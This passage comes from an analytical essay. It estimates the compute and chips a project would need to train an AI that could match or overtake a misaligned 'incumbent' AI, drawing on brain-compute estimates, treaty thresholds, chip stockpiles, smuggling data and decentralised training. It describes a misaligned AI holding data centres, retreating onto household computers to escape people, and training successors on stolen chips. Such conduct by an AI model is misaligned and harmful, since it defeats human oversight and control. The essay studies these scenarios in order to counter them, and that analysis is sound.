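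The two Qwen models compared earlier give only a rough idea of how much reasoning it takes to replace training compute. Better data and methods account for part of the 11-fold saving in training compute, so achieving the same saving through reasoning alone would probably take more than a sevenfold increase in tokens.

Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how much the project will run the model. Suppose a cut in training compute by a factor s raises the running compute by a factor i. The project comes out ahead as long as the running compute it would have needed with the fully trained model is less than

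training compute × (1 − 1/s) / (i − 1)

With the Hex figures, s is 10 and i is 15, so the limit is about 6% of the training compute. For a 10^26 FLOP run, that is about 500 H100-equivalents for a year, or roughly 200 to 1,000 top-model agents. The exchange therefore saves compute for a project that plans a single decisive attack, but full training takes less compute overall for one that needs thousands of agents on guard for years. A project that can't get the chips for full training may have to use the extra compute to run its agents anyway.

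The exchange also has limits that money can't remove. A model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out by thinking longer, which is one reason small distilled models do badly on questions that need knowledge. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise the success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but if each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to 1%. An attacker can easily check whether an attack on a network has worked, but every failure could warn the incumbent and let it fix the weakness.

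### When frontier performance reaches home computers

Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less before. It based this on GPQA, the general knowledge test MMLU, Artificial Analysis's index and LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers is better.

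The lag may be longer for the skills a challenger needs. All four measures are public, so developers can tune small models to them, and none involves a long attack on a computer network. After loading the model, a graphics card also has little memory left for the record of a long session. Still, at 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card, and it matched a DeepSeek model that had been among the best open models less than five months earlier.

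This gives a challenger hardware to run on that no data-centre owner controls. Volunteers could run small copies to watch for intrusions or to occupy machines, as Vermeer imagines digital vermin doing. An incumbent could use the same machines. If it can compress its abilities as well as human developers do, it might run on household computers within about a year of reaching a dangerous level, and people who had retaken every data centre would still have to find it there.

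## How low the requirement could go

A challenger using an undiscovered method might need much less than the starting range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. If 10^24 FLOP could be enough, a project with a few hundred chips lacks only the right method. If every possible method needs at least 10^26 FLOP, the project also needs far more chips.

No theory gives the minimum compute required. The best evidence is that people learn to do science, write software and break into computer networks with one brain each. If researchers can estimate how much computation that learning involves, they know an amount that is enough for at least one design.

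### The compute in a human lifetime

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how fast a computer must be to do any mental task the brain can. His main method is to count the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

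Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single chip with the right software might match a brain.

A second method scales up from the retina, which researchers understand better than the rest of the brain. An old estimate based on detecting edges and motion gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his own is too low. On balance, though, he is more convinced by the arguments that less compute would be enough than by the arguments that the brain's abilities require more.

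Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in that time. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a range of 10^23 to 10^25 for the same period.

Ajeya Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work for her 2020 forecast of when developers could train transformative AI. Her "biological anchors" include the compute used over a human lifetime and the far larger amount used over all of evolution. According to Scene Wiki's *Paul Christiano*, Cotra assumed that a human-level AI would need 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the brain's speed, to allow for AI being less efficient than nature.

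| Assumed speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 30 years | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13, Carlsmith's low end | 10^22 | 3 |
| 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^24 | 320 |
| 10^16, with Cotra's allowance | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 10^17, Carlsmith's high end | 10^26 | 32,000 |

The central figure is 100 to 1,000 times lower than the starting range. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling tenfold a year, ordinary progress would produce that reduction in two to three years. At threefold a year, it would take four to six.

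The requirement could be lower than 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer. But the figure is for the abilities of one person, who knows far less than a 2026 model and works more slowly. A challenger with those abilities would have to run many copies to make up the difference.

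### What the lifetime figure leaves out

People do not start learning from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) argues that this inheritance, together with years of everyday experience, explains much of the apparent gap between people and AI. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the visual cues in a simple video game, for example by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks. Masking the main cues together raised the time people took to finish from under two minutes to over 20. An AI agent in a similar game hardly slowed down when most of these cues disappeared, because it had never relied on them.

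The lifetime figure covers the players' childhood learning but not the evolution that also supplied some of their knowledge. That omission matters only if developers have to repeat evolution's work. Byrnes argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, since it has to fit in a small genome. The genome's size also limits how much detailed knowledge people can inherit, but finding even a simple algorithm can take an enormous search.

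The amount of data is also hard to compare. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. But the child has also been seeing, hearing and touching things, and the essay estimates that this sensory data plausibly matches or exceeds a model's training data. Byrnes replies in the comments that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as others, even though sight, as he recalls, provides more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. This is a good reason to doubt that the volume of sensory data explains the gap.

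Learning from less data also may not take less compute. The essay concludes that most of the plausible ways to close the gap would take more compute, because they involve larger models or a lot of practice in imagined situations. Its author gives a 60% chance that a much bigger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but the model would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current in-car computer has.

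Chips may also be badly suited to what brains do. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 bytes of memory operations in 30 years, far more than an AI training run. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory, so reading 10^24 bytes in 90 days would take about 38,000 of them, compared with the 320 needed for the arithmetic. Developers avoid most of this memory traffic by processing many examples each time the chip reads a parameter. A brain-like algorithm that learned from one experience at a time might not allow that.

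The most serious problem is that nobody knows how to build such a learner. Developers have trained many language models with 10^24 FLOP or more, and these models still fall short of people in some ways, even though they know much more. The brain is evidence that a better method exists, but a project could not use it to estimate how long finding that method would take.

### A different kind of algorithm

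Past trends might be a poor guide to how much compute a new paradigm would save. In an imagined dialogue reproduced on Scene Wiki, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Cotra's forecasting model implies only about a 50-fold gain in efficiency since the start of the deep learning revolution. If that were right, developers could have matched any AI of 2021 by using methods from before the revolution with 50 times as much compute, which he considers absurd. Scene Wiki's commentary interprets this as a complaint that the forecast allows for normal progress but not for a new paradigm.

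Byrnes expects such a change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human cortex has. He thinks the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, runs essentially one general learning algorithm that people use for everything from farming to rocketry. He expects that once researchers understand that algorithm, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train one from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what language models took in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about what seven H100s can do in 90 days.

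His estimate for running the AI comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which adjusts Carlsmith's numbers downwards. He calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 that an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card can perform. He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory. A commenter objects that a brain activates only a few of its connections at any moment, and that graphics chips run neural circuits very differently.

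Training on one card is harder to believe. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second, 30 years of human learning comes to about 10^23 FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 about 90 years at 40% utilisation. Byrnes expects developers to finish in a couple of weeks by running the training in parallel. Doing 10^23 FLOP in that time would take about 200 H100s. To train on a single card in 90 days, the algorithm would have to learn with several hundred times less compute than that. This is possible, since the 10^23 figure rests on an upper bound and people spend little of their lives studying, but the brain is not an example of an algorithm that efficient.

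Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the strongest reply to Byrnes. He argues that someone will make an inefficient version of the new method work with a lot of hardware before anyone has an efficient one. He expects that, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, a developer with a much bigger cluster will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the early version with language models or train it on human examples, which would make progress smoother.

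Greenblatt draws part of his evidence from Go. He estimates that even with a method as strong as AlphaZero, getting far beyond the best human player takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching the level of a skilled one. Another commenter adds that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many improvements that were each useful on their own. Researchers might have to find them one at a time.

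Byrnes answers that a partial version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so the method could look unimportant until it is almost finished. He expects no more than 30 person-years of research between the first impressive result and superintelligence. A third commenter supports him with the example of the steam engine, which engineers developed through a series of cruder machines. Someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece, however, may have nothing that works until the copy is complete.

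In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that when people develop a new kind of machine learning, they quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows. His low estimate of core progress in language models since 2018 fits that view, but he does not consider it strong evidence.

Greenblatt's account seems more likely, because developers with large clusters usually try promising ideas at scale before anyone has made them efficient. Byrnes could still be right about how low the requirement eventually falls. Which of them is right matters to a challenger mainly because it affects who develops such an AI first.

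### How far software could improve

The brain may not be the most efficient learner possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how much software could improve before reaching its limits. They describe the paper, written for the research organisation Forethought, as a rough note whose methods and conclusions are less certain than usual.

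One estimate assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, 100,000 times the compute in a human lifetime. If each of its operations is about as useful as one of the brain's, software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching human learning. The estimate then multiplies this by 10^4 to 10^12 for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, they learn from a lot of poor material, and evolution had to build brains within biological limits. In total, software could become 10^9 to 10^17 times as efficient, with a midpoint of 10^13.

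GPT-6 Astra apparently took closer to 10^27 FLOP to train, so the gap between it and human learning is about 100 times smaller than they assumed. The second factor does not depend on that assumption, and dividing 10^24 FLOP by it would put the floor between 10^12 and 10^20 FLOP. The middle of that range is 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 does in 25 seconds.

The lower end of that range is hard to take literally. By the usual rule for training compute, 10^12 FLOP would train a one-million-parameter model on about 170,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A new method might not follow this rule, but an AI trained with it would still have to take in a lot of information about computer networks before it could attack or defend them.

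The division also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the history of language models suggests otherwise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites projections by Gundlach and colleagues in which training became about 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 for developers who kept increasing their compute, but only 155 times as efficient for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer. If future improvements are similar, software could make the largest runs far more efficient while the compute needed for the smallest useful run falls much less.

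The lowest figure supported by a working example, the human brain, is 10^24 FLOP, and it depends on a disputed estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Any much lower figure is a guess about methods that don't exist.

### Where a proposed treaty draws the line

People who want to prevent dangerous training runs also need to know the minimum compute required, because a legal limit above it would still allow them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, to work on AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and limit unmonitored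 clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s.

In a separate explanation of these numbers, MIRI says that "nobody knows how many FLOP you need" to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The scaling laws that developers use to plan large runs don't provide the figure, because they predict a model's loss, and it is hard to tell from loss which dangerous abilities the model will have. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

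MIRI therefore chose limits well below the 2025 frontier, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had each taken four to five times the 10^24 FLOP that the ban would allow. MIRI also expected the treaty to take one to two years to come into force, by which time the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model.

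The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP works only if nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute using the methods that exist when the treaty begins. Inspectors would check that approved runs use only those methods. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP works only if nobody can train one with that much compute, even after further research in secret. MIRI set the lower limit high enough that hobbyists would not break it by accident, but concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s.

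MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that inspectors might notice. That assumes the chips run at roughly their full 16-bit speed, or half their full 8-bit speed. At 40% of 16-bit speed, the same cluster would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 18 days to reach 10^22.

One commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. That is 27 hours on one H100 at full speed, or almost three days at 40% of that speed. Governments could hardly enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wants a plan that does not depend on enforcing it.

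Another commenter considers the 16-chip cap too low. At half speed, 16 chips would need 1,981 years to repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. The commenter assumes that methods become ten times as efficient and would allow 64 chips, which would still take about 50 years. But the central estimate of software progress is a tenfold gain in a single year. With a hundredfold gain, 64 chips would need only five years, so the higher cap is safe only if the treaty's ban on research works.

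Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals for outright bans that begin at anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. These thresholds differ partly because of different views of what governments would accept, so they are not estimates of the minimum compute needed. A ban that began at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed almost every training run up to 2026, including those of the models that broke into the UK's hardest test network.

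In August 2026, Barnett described how any such limit could eventually fail. If software keeps improving, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controlling compute would then probably be infeasible. He does not say when this might happen. An RTX 4090 at 40% utilisation does about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days, and the starting range for a challenger is roughly 400,000 to 4 million times that. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, it would come within reach of one card in six to seven years. At threefold a year it would take 12 to 14 years, and at 60-fold, the highest rate Barnett cites, three to four. These dates are probably too early, because a single card would benefit least from improvements that work best at large scale.

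Barnett also discusses a new, much more efficient paradigm, which could make compute limits obsolete without such a gradual decline. He considers both developments almost impossible to reverse, because there is no way to erase knowledge of a method.

### Why a low floor also helps the incumbent

A training method that needs little compute would let the challenger start with hardware it could realistically get, but an incumbent that knew the method could use it too. Suppose both sides can train a human-level system with 10^24 FLOP. The challenger does this on 320 H100s in 90 days. An incumbent with OpenAI's fleet from the end of 2025 could do a run about 5,400 times as large in the same time. The method helps both sides equally, so it cancels out of the catch-up formula. By the Hex formula, a player with 1/5,400 of its rival's compute wins about one game in 46,000.

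The method could even widen the gap between the incumbent and the challenger. If it works better at larger scales, as the transformer did, the incumbent gains more from it than the challenger does. If Greenblatt is right about the order of events, whoever has the biggest clusters will be using an early version more than a year before a small project can. If that is the incumbent, it could be far ahead by the time the method needs little enough compute for a small project to use.

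The challenger benefits most if the incumbent can't or won't use the method, perhaps because it has lost its training clusters or does not trust a successor. The challenger's researchers might also discover the method first and keep it secret. This is more plausible if Byrnes is right that a small team could go quickly from a first impressive result to superintelligence. The incumbent's larger training runs matter less if the challenger only has to reach a fixed level of capability.

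A project that needs only 320 chips is also easier to hide, and several groups could try independently in case the incumbent finds one of them. But Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence, and any of them might produce another misaligned system. An incumbent that people had driven out of the large data centres could also train its own successor on a few hundred stolen chips.

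## The total in chips, set against ways of obtaining them

The separate estimates combine into one formula:

chips = (reference compute × capability target × experiment multiplier) / (software gain × FLOP per chip) + copies × chips per copy

The reference compute is the amount used to train a known model with the methods of its time. The capability target multiplies that amount, so a target of 1 means matching the model and 10 means reaching ten times its effective compute. The experiment multiplier covers trial runs and failed ideas as well as the final run. The software gain is how far the compute requirement has fallen since the reference model came out. One H100 supplies 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, or about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year.

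The last term adds to the total only if a project runs copies while it is still training. A project that finishes training first can switch its chips to running copies, so it needs only the larger of the two amounts.

### Three worked cases

| | Narrow system on open weights | Parity with a frozen incumbent | Overtaking a growing incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
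| Capability target | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Experiment multiplier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Software gain | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| H100s for 90 days | 3,900 | 48,000 | 4.8 million |
| H100s for one year | 950 | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| Copies to run | 1,000 | 10,000 | 580,000 |
| H100-equivalents for copies, at 1.5 each | 1,500 | 15,000 | 870,000 |
| Sum, with a 90-day programme | 5,400 | 63,000 | 5.7 million |

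The narrow system starts from Kimi K3, which took a guessed 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A target of 0.2 means adding a fifth of that compute, roughly the proportion DeepSeek added to V3 to make R1. The software gain is 1 because the project would use much the same methods as K3's developer. If the work is mostly reinforcement learning, which gets a third to a quarter of the normal output from each chip, the project would need 12,000 to 15,000 H100s instead of 3,900.

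The reference for parity is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run and well inside the range for the 2026 frontier. A tenfold software gain is about a year of open progress at the central rate and already includes the savings from distillation. The multiplier of 3 is slightly below the best guess of 4 and includes no compute for alignment work. With a multiplier of 4 and a quarter to a half more compute for alignment, parity takes 80,000 to 96,000 H100s for 90 days.

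The third column assumes that the challenger is ready after a year and that the incumbent's training compute grows fivefold in that time. The challenger aims for twice the incumbent's level at that point, so the target is 10. That would win about 70% of games by the Hex formula. The software gain is 1 because the column assumes that better methods help both sides equally. The number of copies matches that of an incumbent running them on half of a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025. The challenger would need more copies to match an incumbent whose fleet kept growing.

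### Which input moves the total most

The next table varies one input of the parity case at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Favourable value | H100s for 90 days | Unfavourable value | H100s for 90 days | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gain | 50 | 10,000 | 2 | 240,000 | 25x |
| Reference compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 96,000 | 10x |
| Experiment multiplier | 2 | 32,000 | 10 | 160,000 | 5x |
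| Work done per chip | double | 24,000 | half | 96,000 | 4x |

The software gain matters most. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, a gain of 2 takes less than four months of shared progress and a gain of 50 takes 20 months. If it falls threefold a year, a gain of 2 takes about eight months and a gain of 50 about three and a half years. The date of the takeover could therefore matter as much as the dispute over the yearly rate. With no time for progress, the gain is 1 and parity requires 480,000 H100s.

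Setting every input in the table to its favourable value gives about 640 H100s, and setting them all to the unfavourable one gives 3.2 million. Neither is likely, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction. If the four errors are independent and the ranges are about equally trustworthy, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 5,000 to 430,000 H100s. Better measurements of the software gain could narrow that range.

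These ranges don't include a learning method as efficient as the human brain might be. If such a method needed only 10^24 FLOP for the final run, the gain would be 500-fold and parity would take about 1,000 H100s.

### What a longer project changes

If the incumbent stops improving, a longer project needs fewer chips. With 12,000 H100s for a year, the final run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes four months and leaves eight for experiments. A two-year project would need only 6,000, and any further progress in methods would reduce that number again. A longer project doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to run copies of the model, since 10,000 agents working at once need the same hardware however long the training took.

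Against a growing incumbent, extra time raises the target as well. If the incumbent's training compute grows fivefold a year and the project uses its chips for all T years, it needs

chips = 240,000 × 5^T / T

A project needs the fewest chips, a little over a million H100s, if it lasts about seven and a half months. A one-year project needs 1.2 million, and a two-year project needs 3 million.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on how fast the incumbent improves. If the incumbent's training compute stayed flat, a one-year project would need only 240,000 H100s to reach twice its level. If its compute grew as assumed and it also improved its software sixfold, with the challenger getting none of that improvement, the requirement would rise from 1.2 million H100s to 7 million.

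The comparisons with supply use the 90-day totals for the narrow system and for parity, and the one-year total of 1.2 million chips for overtaking the incumbent. Most of the supply figures are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes as an imperfect proxy for real performance.

### Stockpiles held before a takeover

A government or company could set chips aside in advance. Nobody seems to have published the size of any such reserve, so the best guide to what is possible is the total stock of chips it would come from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all AI chips sold by the start of 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Reaching parity with a tenfold software gain would take 0.3% of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million in 2026, so the stock has probably grown a lot since the start of the year.

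Who owns the chips limits how many a project could obtain. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the incumbent had all of their data centres, the other 29% would still have been about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, and overtaking the incumbent would take more than a quarter of that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, so most other governments have little on their own territory.

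xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed about 300 megawatts. At the same price and power per chip, a parity reserve of 48,000 chips would cost $1.7 billion and draw 72 megawatts. All of Colossus would be enough for parity if the software gain were above about 2.4.

Newer chips make the reserve cheaper. Based on the speeds and prices in Epoch AI's sales data, about 19,000 of Nvidia's B300s provide as much computing power as 48,000 H100s. At $43,000 each, they would cost about $820 million, not including servers and buildings.

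A reserve of chips bought once would soon be too small. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so, assuming the same software gain, matching next year's frontier would take 240,000 H100s, and matching the following year's would take 1.2 million. A government that wanted to stay able to match any incumbent that appeared would have to keep buying chips at the industry's pace. Chips also wear out, generally after several years, though people dispute exactly how long they last.

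A stockpile could therefore easily meet the narrow case, and could reach parity at every gain in the range, if someone pays for it in time. Overtaking the incumbent would take about as much computing capacity as the largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site with 81,000 H100-equivalents has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million, almost exactly the number required. But an incumbent would want to use that data centre too.

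### Chips diverted from ordinary trade

Large numbers of chips already move outside ordinary trade. The best-measured flow is into China, in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, almost 300,000 in total, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of cases went undetected. Epoch AI thinks that anywhere from 10% to 80% of the flow might have been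 detected. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated a total of 452,000.

The largest single case is against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China, and that he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth arrived, in April and May 2025. At the same dollar-to-chip conversion, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the number needed for parity at the central gain.

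As a separate check, trade statistics show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Supermicro rate, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or 120,000 if the servers held older H100s at $25,000 each. The 660,000 figure probably already includes these chips.

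The diverted chips went to many buyers, so one project should expect to get only a fraction of them. A tenth of the 2025 flow would be 48,000 H100-equivalents, which is also the number needed for parity at a tenfold gain. At a gain of 2, parity would take half of everything diverted that year, and at a gain of 50 only 2%. The narrow system would take less than 1% of the year's flow, while overtaking the incumbent would take two and a half times the whole flow.

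Diversion also depends on legal production. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 were roughly 3% of the world's stock, so if the factories stopped or the incumbent took their output, there would soon be little left to divert. While production continues, even a small share of it is a large number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. Parity at the central gain would take 2.4% of that quarter's shipments.

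### Older data-centre chips

The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has 31.5% of an H100's speed. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 900,000 A100s sold from early 2022 to the end of 2023, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The data leave out the A100s Nvidia sold before 2022.

With a tenfold software gain, parity would take 153,000 A100s, about a sixth of that total. With a twofold gain, it would take 765,000, or 85% of the total, which no project could realistically collect. The narrow system would take about 12,000.

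Older chips use more electricity for the same work. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but matching one H100 with A100s takes about 1,270 watts. The 153,000 A100s would draw 61 megawatts. A whole site typically needs about twice as much power as its chips, so this one would need about 120 megawatts. A group that obtained the chips could still lack a site with enough power to run them.

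By late 2026 the H100 is an older chip. Nvidia sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s between 2022 and late 2025, and they will come onto the second-hand market as their owners replace them. Reaching parity would take 1.1% of them at a gain of 10 and 5.6% at a gain of 2. Overtaking would take 28%, which would mean buying out several of the largest owners.

Older chips are much worse at running copies than at training. Based on the agent test described earlier, which probably overstates the gap, running 10,000 copies would take 240,000 H100s, five times as many as training, instead of 15,000 H100-equivalents of new hardware. A project that relied on old chips might be able to train a challenger but not run enough copies of it.

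### Why scattered chips do not count in full

People own many gaming cards. At the published speed used earlier, an RTX 4090 is about a twelfth as fast as an H100, so parity at the central gain would take 580,000 cards and the narrow system 46,000. Both counts are too low, because a card in someone's home contributes far less to a training run than it would in a data centre.

Large training runs depend on conditions that homes don't offer. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, lists three: very fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that one operator owns. Each training step has to wait for the slowest chip. Even in a data centre, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Volunteers who switch off their computers at night would cause far more, although software that lets machines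 join and leave a run can handle much of this disruption.

Memory is a harder limit. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's weights alone would fill more than 230 cards, and the extra copies needed for full training, described earlier, would bring the total to about 1,600. In the most common design for training over the internet, every participant holds the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that the participant with the least memory then limits the model's size. The alternative is to give each machine a few layers and pass intermediate results between machines. This works better for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the arithmetic.

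Home internet connections would also be too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so exchanging one full update at that speed would take about eight days. Its training needed about 235,000 updates, and exchanging them all would take about 5,000 years.

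Developers have greatly reduced the amount of data that participants need to exchange. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains alone for many steps and then shares only the combined result. Participants can also send just the largest changes, at low precision, and keep the rest for later rounds. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each exchange more than 146-fold. Together these would cut the 5,000 years to just over one. That is still too slow for a home connection, but better compression or a faster line could close the gap. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues at Pluralis Research, 2026) reports a more than 40-fold increase in throughput on connections of about 200 megabits a second. Its method matched uncompressed results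 when training an existing model further, which is what the narrow system requires.

Splitting up the training also wastes some of the work. Going from one DiLoCo participant to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute, so the project needs 1.5 times as many FLOP to compensate. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by another 1.5, 10,000 participants need about six times as many FLOP as one. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tested anything near that scale. With a sixfold penalty, parity would take 3.5 million RTX 4090s and the narrow system 280,000.

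Under the same rule, the loss is much smaller for a project with a few large sites. Eight data centres would need 72,000 H100s in total for parity instead of 48,000, and dedicated fibre between the sites could reduce the loss further.

An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so 3.5 million cards could draw about 1.6 gigawatts, nearly 50 times as much as 48,000 H100s. The cards could be spread across many buildings, but someone would still have to pay for the electricity.

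The largest runs so far are small by comparison. The table uses the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run over the internet | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s that could match it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 19 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 93 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 150 |

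Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens, so the compression does not seem to have hurt its performance much. But the narrow system's final training run is more than eight times as large as Covenant-72B's, and the final run for parity is about a hundred times as large. Covenant-72B also wasn't trained on gaming cards. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to supply at least eight B200s, which together equal about 20 H100s.

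TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls a 2026 run with 100 billion parameters the largest yet. The run used 48 A100s in five American data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of a single site. Those chips equal 15 H100s, and at that speed they would need nearly four years to match Covenant-72B's training compute. Orion-100B shows that single chips in different places can train a big model together, but the run probably used very little compute.

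Volunteers have done useful work on a small scale. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a community that used consumer hardware to finish a run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, a chip from 2017. The largest volunteer computing project of any kind, the protein simulation network Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that such a network could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. After a sixfold penalty, only about 3.5 × 10^24 of that would be useful, which is slightly less than the narrow system's final run requires and far less than its experiments require.

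When Epoch AI reviewed training runs over the internet in December 2025, their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It estimated that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The upper figure is based on the $30 billion of equipment in the Bitcoin network, which shows how much money a decentralised project can attract, though Bitcoin machines can't train AI. Growth hasn't been steady since. The network that trained Covenant-72B spent the summer of 2026 on a competition that produced a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

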